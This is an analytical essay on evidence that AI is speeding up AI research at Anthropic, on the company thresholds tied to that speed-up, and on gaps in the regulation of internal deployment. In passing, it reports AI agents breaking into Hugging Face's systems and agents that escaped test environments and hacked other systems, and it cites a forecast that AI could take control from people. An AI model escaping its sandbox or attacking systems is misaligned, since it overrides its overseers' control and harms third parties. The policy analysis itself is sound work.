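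The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines results from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, according to an online explainer called *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few models have taken every test, so the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In a common form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

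score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit better scores 73%.

The formula also implies that gains in capability are harder to detect on easy benchmarks. A model four units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 98.2%, and one five units above it scores 99.3%. A few faulty questions could hide that difference, even though the same gain in capability would raise a score of 50% to 73%. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the newest scores, which matter most for detecting an acceleration, may also be the least precise.

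Analysts measure a change of pace by fitting one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. METR's result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models therefore gained about as much in the year after October 2025 as they would have gained in two years at the earlier pace.

Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. This range deserves more attention than the confidence interval, which accounts only for random variation within a single method. A result of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR also noted that the earlier rate might have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like a speed-up.

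When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, and METR gave two possible explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case some of the later rise only corrects that error and the real speed-up was well below 2. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make their scores misleading and the figure for Anthropic alone probably the better guide.

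Anthropic's estimates were similar. In a public document in August, it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. These results all come from one company's data, so they support one another less than they seem to.

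Part of the rise came with Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model, considers two explanations other than a lasting acceleration. Leaked information suggested that Mythos belonged to a new class of larger models, so an unusual amount of computing power might have produced a single jump, after which progress would slow again. Anthropic might also tune its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores on the index.

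Faster growth in training compute now looks like a weak explanation for the acceleration. METR saw the relevant data and was confident that this was not the cause. The unreleased models that Mowshowitz cites as evidence against a one-off jump also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Tuning to internal benchmarks is harder to rule out, because outsiders cannot run most of those tests.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

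METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project take the same figure from METR's report.

The 80% applies only to recent progress. METR thought that factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial speedup in late 2025. It also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". So AI must have sped up research mainly by working under people's direction. Anthropic's own ratings fit this, with AI leading 26% of the research in August but doing none of it fully autonomously.

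Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% estimate. This is a serious gap, because a government needs to know the cause of the acceleration as well as its size to judge whether the transition has started.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that computing power might still account for much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also need computing power for experiments. If AI helps them produce more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test those ideas. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and research compute 0.45. If both grew fourfold, the extra labour alone would make algorithms improve 2.1 times as fast, and the extra compute would multiply that by another 1.9. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for such an increase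 in compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

This is a good argument about what Anthropic had reason to do, but it doesn't show what the company did. METR saw data on computing power and may already have allowed for the effect. The two estimates may also measure slightly different things. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, then AI started the acceleration, which would still weaken if the supply of chips stopped growing.

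### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra used this reasoning to estimate the uplift at Anthropic. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The calculation first separates gains due to better algorithms from gains due to larger training runs. Suppose that a capabilities index used to rise by 10 points a year, with 5 points from each. If the pace doubles to 20 points and larger training runs still contribute 5, better algorithms must contribute 15, three times as much as before. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the original rise, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR was unsure about both the size of the speed-up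 and AI's share of it.

This assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, as METR's findings suggest. If it had grown faster, algorithms would have needed to improve less.

Finding better algorithms in turn takes labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, AI would have to make researchers four times as fast to double the speed of AI progress, and nine times as fast to triple it.

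The equation also assumes that labour can partly substitute for computing power, for example because researchers with more time to think choose better experiments. If labour were a poor substitute for experiments, even an enormous uplift might not double the pace, and something else would have to explain the acceleration.

Finally, Cotra accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. In the past, companies overcame this by hiring more people and buying more chips. When progress speeds up, they use up the easier ideas sooner but don't hire any faster, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift after several months of faster progress is about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less. If ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than Cotra assumes, or if the acceleration started more recently, the necessary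 uplift stays closer to the range of 4 to 9.

The next table shows how much the result depends on the earlier assumptions. Each row changes one assumption, with no adjustment for ideas becoming harder to find. In rows where the overall pace changes, the calculation assumes that algorithms previously provided between half and two-thirds of progress.

| Assumption | Speed-up in algorithms | Speed-up in labour |
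|---|---|---|
| Cotra's original assumptions | 2 to 3 times | 4 to 9 times |
| Labour matters slightly more than compute (0.55 and 0.45) | 2 to 3 times | 3.5 to 7.4 times |
| AI raised the overall pace to 1.7 times the old rate | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4.2 to 5.8 times |
| AI raised the overall pace to 1.4 times the old rate | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| Experiment compute grew by the same factor as labour | 2 to 3 times | 2 to 3 times |

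The last row applies Tadepalli's objection to Cotra's calculation, which changes the result the most. Researchers would still work two or three times as fast, which is a large effect but far less than ten times. Figures for Anthropic's research compute would show which row is closest to the truth.

Cotra compares an uplift of ten to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is a larger gain than having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate some of one another's work. In April, a writer for Redwood Research similarly defined an uplift of four as the level at which Anthropic would be as happy to keep its AI as to lose all of it and have every technical employee get through four hours of work, including meetings, in each hour. The writer thought it very unlikely at the time that Anthropic had reached even this level.

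Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, which is surprisingly close to 10. But technical workers have often overestimated how much AI helps them, so their report adds little support for that figure. Kwa estimated a much lower uplift, about 2.5, from the amount of code that Anthropic produced in the second quarter. His estimate covers an earlier period and only the effect of coding agents, so both estimates could be right if AI became much more useful over the summer or began to help more with choosing and interpreting experiments.

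### The other companies

Google DeepMind's account of its own progress is the best evidence against a general acceleration. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

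If the report is accurate, a leading company can hand most of its coding to AI without making faster progress. The difference from Anthropic may be real, since Google's staff still take part in most code changes and Anthropic may have automated more of the work around the code. It may also come from the companies' use of different indexes, since a speed-up could show up in one and not the other. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with some companies having sped up more than others.

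Google DeepMind's position soon became less clear. The News International reported in November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. An index that a company has tracked over time is better evidence than a remark in an interview, particularly because people use "recursive self-improvement" for even modest help from AI. But the remark came more than a month after the report, and AI's contribution at Anthropic seems to have grown considerably within a few months.

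The public evidence on OpenAI shows more about how much the company uses AI than about how fast its models are improving. For example, the hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute devoted to coding models doesn't show that its researchers make progress faster. Mowshowitz considers METR's result consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic have said about themselves, but both companies benefit when investors believe their technology is advancing quickly.

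### How forecasters reacted

METR's report changed many forecasts within two weeks. The AI Futures Project made one of the largest revisions. It calculated that an AI-driven speed-up to 1.7 times the old rate had come five months earlier than in its *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, it had estimated less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, even with its most aggressive model.

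Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when AI would be good enough for a company to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers. One method extends the recent trend in "research taste", roughly the ability to choose good experiments.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
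| Continue the rise in Anthropic's automation ratings | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

For the last method, the group ran its model many times with different inputs and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had raised the pace to 1.7 times by November 2026. When the futures also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because in those futures AI's contribution grew more slowly than usual. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

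The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most rely on Anthropic's data or the opinions of its staff, and the full model assumes that METR was right. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their earlier model had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion. That earlier model may have been badly mistaken, but a result this surprising is also a reason to suspect the measurement.

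Cotra warns that if the speed-up compounds, so that better AI makes research faster still, continuing the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. Christiano has called for a pause.

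In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says his forecast for superintelligence changed over about three months. Earlier in the year he would have put it most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027. METR's report was part of the reason. He was also impressed by how fast AI had improved in subjects where a computer can check the answers, and asked what that implied for AI research.

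Mowshowitz is more moderate, and thinks the chance that an AI able to take over AI research arrives in 2027 is somewhat below half. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He also thinks much of the revision was overdue. If so, its size exaggerates how much new information METR's report provided.

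### Why sceptics remain unconvinced

Salvaggio objects that recent progress has come largely in work a computer can mark, and this objection applies to METR's estimate. METR measured performance on well-specified tasks and described the link to broader ability as uncertain. The pace of progress could therefore have doubled on tests of programming and mathematics while models improved no faster than before in the judgement that open-ended research requires.

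However, this does not explain why test scores have risen faster. If METR is right that AI's help caused most of the acceleration, then AI has already been useful in real research at Anthropic, and that research is not a set of well-specified tasks. The objection is stronger against forecasts that AI will soon do everything researchers do.

One of Naam's two objections is that test scores exaggerate what AI does in real work. This matters for predicting what AI can do, but a constant exaggeration would not create an acceleration. If tests had always overstated the length of tasks that models can handle by a factor of 30, the measured length would still have doubled just as quickly. To explain the acceleration, the exaggeration would have to have grown since October 2025, which might have happened if Anthropic had begun to train its models more intensively on tasks that resemble its tests.

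Naam also objected in September, before METR's report, that the feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself. METR's finding does not refute this, because AI could double the pace of research and then run into harder problems that hold progress at the new rate or slow it down again. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so sceptics cannot examine it.

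### Which claims the evidence supports

It is well established that AI progress is fast, and even Naam agrees. AI also clearly does a substantial share of the research at Anthropic, though under human supervision. Progress has probably accelerated at Anthropic, and AI is probably the main cause, but the evidence of acceleration across the industry is mixed.

METR's analysis can show that the pace of progress changed, but not whether it is still rising. It fits one straight line to the scores after October 2025, which gives a single average pace for the whole period. Anthropic's progress may have settled at a faster, steady pace or kept speeding up throughout the year. The published ratio of 1.9 fits both possibilities, and the difference matters a great deal for what happens in 2027.

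The claim that the acceleration can sustain itself has the least support. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each extra point on the capabilities index to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4x from one of the company's 2026 models, and now report about 12x. If models gained 7 points in between, which is half a year's progress at the industry's recent rate, the uplift grew by about 17% per point, just above the requirement. If they gained 10 points, because Anthropic was moving faster than the industry, it grew by only about 12% per point, which is below the requirement.

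This calculation is too rough to settle the question, because both uplift figures are based on people's impressions and the two surveys may have asked different questions. But the loop appeared well short of the requirement at the start of the year, and it may now be close. Governments therefore can't assume that the speed-up will stop at a factor of two, though nobody has shown that it will continue.

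The transition has probably begun at Anthropic, judging by the most useful marker for policy, which is a much faster pace with good evidence that AI is the cause. That conclusion depends heavily on METR's judgement about evidence that the public cannot see. The best way to find out whether Anthropic is an exception would be an outside assessment of Google DeepMind or OpenAI using the same methods.

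## Thresholds that tie a sign to an action

Anthropic wrote down in advance what it would do if AI doubled the pace of its progress. In November 2026, Anthropic and outside researchers disagreed about whether that had happened. Their disagreement is the best test so far of whether anyone can decide beforehand how to respond to a sign.

A threshold is a value of a sign, set in advance, at which a specified action is required. The trigger is the event that starts the action, usually a formal finding that the sign has reached the threshold. An early-warning threshold is set below the level at which the danger begins, so crossing it means that people should prepare and does not mean that disaster is close.

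American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. Because the threshold is set in advance, nobody has to debate during a crash whether to stop trading. But exchanges know the index within seconds, whereas METR needed about a year of data to estimate how much Anthropic had sped up.

### Why agree on the response first

An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if this happens, we will do that." It saves time because people debate what to do before the evidence arrives. It also lets people agree on a response when they disagree about the future. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up research gives up little by promising to act if it does, and someone who expects it to happen soon gets a written promise of action.

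The same feature makes such promises fragile. A company that never expected to have to keep its promise may look for a way out when the condition is met, and by then it may have far more money at stake. People who write the condition years ahead may also choose the wrong sign.

AI companies adopted the idea in 2023. The organisation now called METR proposed that they publish "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic published the first that September. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a summary of the company's later revision, describes the original as a set of "conditional, or if-then, commitments". OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

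An early-warning threshold has to leave enough time for the response. On a capabilities index, the gap between the threshold and the dangerous level should be at least

gap = pace × (time to notice + time to prepare)

Suppose the index rises by 1 point a month, and a company needs 4 months to notice that the index has crossed the threshold and 12 months to build better security. The threshold should be 16 points below the level where the danger begins. If the pace then doubles, the index covers those 16 points in 8 months. The company spends the first 4 months noticing, so it has finished only a third of the security work when the danger begins.

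Anthropic's 2023 policy included a buffer of this kind, set at a sixfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the buffer gives about ten months' warning, but only five if the pace doubles. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine the right size.

### What Anthropic's threshold requires

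Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has a threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider it crossed if the company determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also consider it crossed if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

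1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

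Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow threefold a year, so effective compute grew ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 81, so the threshold is 81-fold growth in a year, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to reach the threshold.

Once its models cross the threshold, Anthropic plans to do five things:

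- pursue ambitious research on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems;
- test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
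- publish reports on all this work, with a review by at least one independent expert.

Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop or even slow model training. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety plans. Anthropic calls those goals ambitious but achievable, but not hard commitments.

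The requirement for outside review is firmer: it becomes compulsory when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers receive everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

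Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. A company past the threshold should make a strong case that even attackers backed by powerful states could not steal its models, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them, and that the models have no dangerous goals of their own. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard if its rivals don't.

### The dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed it

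In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More seriously, the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

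METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, as did the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore reasonable, but its argument was poor, which is tolerable only while models are far from a threshold.

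In June, METR (2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. This suggests that Anthropic was still some way from replacing its researchers, and the debate since then has been about acceleration.

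Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Brinsa reports that the private version called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded a factor of two. METR, which read both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic conceded versions of several objections without changing its conclusions.

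Anthropic amended its share prospectus on 2 November. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, quotes the new passages. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on internal measurements and what it expected of its next models. It had determined that no existing model met the threshold, but was still assessing the data. It also admitted that it had been slow to notice large increases in the speed of its research in the past, and might be again.

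Three days later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the company's "early warning threshold". These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. The next day, Cotra concluded from METR's separate report on the pace of progress that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

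Some of this disagreement arises because METR reviewed the models of July, while Cotra relied on evidence that ran to October. Most of the rest is about how much proof the threshold requires. Under the policy, AI's role in causing a doubling only has to be plausible, but Anthropic has to "observe or expect" the doubling itself, and the company never says how sure it must be. Anthropic could therefore deny having crossed the threshold while METR called it plausible that it had, without either being wrong about the evidence.

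Anthropic's earlier rules, from October 2024, required the company to make a positive case that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold. It could hardly have made that case if it privately thought it plausible that it had crossed one. Under the July 2026 policy, the threshold counts as crossed only when Anthropic determines that it is.

Anthropic should probably treat the threshold as crossed. METR's estimate of the speed-up was close to 2 but uncertain, and reaching certainty could take many months. Treating the threshold as crossed by mistake would do little harm, because the main consequences are more security research, better records and an outside review. The best argument on Anthropic's side is that its second condition also requires the trend to seem likely to bring even greater acceleration, which can't be determined from METR's published figures.

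### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading companies set different thresholds. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of how it manages severe risks. The current version, from April 2025, has two thresholds for "AI self-improvement", called High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two, one for accelerating AI research and one for automating it.

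| Threshold | Where the line lies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | AI doubles the fastest earlier pace, or could replace all research staff | Security research, record-keeping, tests of behaviour and outside review |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
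| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger protection against theft and a safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Still stronger protection and a safety case |

(A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Google DeepMind extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that reach these levels, as well as public release.)

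OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* attaches its strongest response to its upper threshold, Critical. It requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This matters for automated research, which relies on internal deployment.

But a fivefold speed-up is a very high threshold. A company whose pace of progress had doubled would be past Anthropic's threshold and still far from this one. Requiring the speed-up to last for several months could also delay the finding until it is too late. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, progress goes from five to 11 times its starting pace in about two months, so if a company waited three months to confirm the fivefold pace, progress would already be much faster by then.

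OpenAI's other test for Critical, a superhuman AI research scientist, is meant to give earlier warning. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never explains how such a system would differ from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It adds that self-improvement was the only risk category no outside group tested for OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5. It also criticises the company for not defining the safeguards a Critical model would need. If OpenAI keeps its promise to halt, the lack of defined safeguards could stop development for longer than the danger required and put the company under great pressure to define them hastily.

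Google DeepMind's threshold for acceleration is the simplest of the five, but the word "substantially" leaves the company a lot of discretion. The threshold also depends on what AI has already done, so Google DeepMind could cross it only after progress had sped up. The company reported no significant speed-up in October, which suggests that it did not think it had crossed the threshold.

No company has yet announced that it has crossed its highest threshold for automated research, but OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks shows how such a decision might be disputed. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over whether the company had crossed its Critical threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the break-in did not count, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. The threshold may instead have required a more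 serious attack, one that gained deep control of a computer's operating system.

Later, when OpenAI tested a newer model, it announced within a day that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. For an early warning, acting when a capability can't be ruled out is a better rule than waiting for proof. If Anthropic had applied the same rule to its acceleration threshold, the private doubts in its August report would probably have triggered a response.

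### When the pace is known only afterwards

Evidence about the pace of progress comes late. Anthropic tried to allow for this by including an expected doubling in its threshold, which should let it act on a forecast. Its prospectus shows how hard this is to apply. The company said it might soon meet the threshold, given what it expected of its next models, but it did not consider that expectation strong enough to meet the threshold already.

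A company could also attach a mild response to a sign that it can measure quickly. Suppose Anthropic had promised to invite outside reviewers once AI led a quarter of its research. Anthropic's own ratings put that share at 26% in August, so it would have had to invite them more than two months before METR published its estimate of the pace. If the sign were a false alarm, the company would only have commissioned a review earlier than necessary.

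Anthropic could reserve its more demanding responses for when it has stronger evidence about the pace of AI progress. It acknowledges that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding consequences, but it had not done so by July.

### When one company crosses first

A company that stops at a threshold may let a less careful rival overtake it. Anthropic gives this as its main reason for no longer promising to pause on its own. It argues that if responsible companies stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

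It therefore made its promises to delay depend on what competitors do:

| Situation once Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as long as it takes to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
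| Neither is clear | No delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic will probably be in the last situation most of the time, because its promise to delay when it is ahead binds it only if it has clear evidence about models that its competitors keep secret. In November 2026 it had Google DeepMind's statement that progress there had not sped up, but much less evidence about the pace at OpenAI. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. One company's secrecy can therefore release another from its promise, even if neither wants that.

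OpenAI has a similar exception. According to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), the company may change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

These exceptions are reasonable for a response such as a halt, which does little good if everyone else continues, but much less so for better records or outside reviews, which help a company find problems in its own models whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this distinction, since its plans for security, record-keeping and review do not depend on what competitors do.

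### When a company moves the line

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research, or what follows from it, four times since introducing it.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Introduces a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Splits it in two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy and drops the pledge to pause |
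| April 2026 | Changes how it decides whether its models have crossed the threshold |
| July 2026 | Excludes cases in which AI only keeps progress from slowing down |

The rewrite in February caused the most controversy. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have stopped training a model past a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor quotes a board member saying that the new system avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive saying that unilateral promises made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz replies that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

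If a pause by one company would make the world less safe, as Anthropic believes, keeping the promise would do harm. But competition was already intense when Anthropic made the promise, and the purpose of an if-then commitment is to hold when keeping it becomes difficult. If a company withdraws a commitment for a reason it could have predicted, its next commitment will be less believable.

The July revision could matter a great deal. Suppose ideas became so much harder to find that the pace of progress would have halved without AI, but AI kept it unchanged. AI would then be doubling the speed of progress compared with a world without it. Anthropic decided not to count this toward the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

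That is a good reason if the danger is acceleration, but a poor one if the danger is that people no longer understand or control the research, because that risk depends on how much of the work AI does. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage, which covers part of this risk. Still, Anthropic made the acceleration threshold harder to cross only weeks before it had to report whether it had crossed that threshold.

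Anthropic's commercial interests also give outsiders a reason to be wary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's original prospectus to mean that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A company with such a plan has a strong incentive to commit itself to only mild action if the plan succeeds.

Revisions can also make a policy stricter. IT之家 reports that Anthropic is considering a revision that would keep the development of its most advanced models under human control, even if Claude became able to design its successors alone. A ban on all revisions would prevent this one too, and would have left Anthropic with tests it had found misleading.

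Under the July policy, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic has to publish each new version, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object. A waiting period of a few months for any change that loosens a threshold would give them time. Anthropic could also report its results under both the old and the new definitions for a year, so that readers could tell whether its models had stayed below the threshold or the company had changed it.

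## Who can see inside the companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide whether they have crossed their own thresholds, using evidence that few outsiders can check. The law does little to change this because most AI rules apply when a company releases a model, but a model can speed up research as soon as the company's staff start using it, which may be months earlier.

Suppose a company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and the model doubles the pace of research. By the release date, the company has made as much progress as it would have made in eight months at the old pace, and its researchers may have already replaced the model that outsiders are just starting to test.

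### Why internal use is hard to see

Once a model is on sale, customers complain about it, academics test it and rivals study it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal use produces none of these signals. Outsiders learn about such use only if the company or one of its employees tells them.

Internal models can also be riskier than the public versions. Companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, because refusals interfere with research. Companies may also let a model read private code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Tests of the public version don't reliably show what a model can do with those permissions.

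More of the work is likely to move out of sight. Piper (2026) writes in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic both intend to hand as much of their research as possible to AI within about two years, leaving people mostly to read the results. Piper concludes that the companies need regulation.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 (September 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) come closest to covering companies' internal use of their models. The public reports they require are due when a model is released, but both laws also require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send regulators a confidential summary of those assessments every three months.

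Both laws require a company to review its assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" internally. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours it runs or how much the company's research depends on it.

Companies also decide which changes to a model are large enough to report. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was big enough to report. Regulators will eventually receive the quarterly summary, but it need not include the test results, and they have no independent way to check it.

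California protects employees who report dangers, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that research had doubled in speed might not qualify.

The European Union's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Kwon and Casper interpret this to include internal deployment in the EU, but it is unclear whether the Act applies when the staff using the model are in California. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that developing a commercial model should not count as such research.

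A code of practice explains how companies can comply with the Act. Companies that sign it must assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. But they must send the authorities a detailed report, with test results, only when they place a model "on the market". An explanatory passage in the Act suggests that building a model into a system already in service counts as placing it on the market. If that interpretation holds, officials should receive detailed reports on most internal models. Otherwise they will mainly see a high-level description of each company's safety procedures.

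Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after AI agents from both companies got out of test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation may clarify how far the law reaches, since some lawyers think the research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, companies will probably claim the same exemption for automated research.

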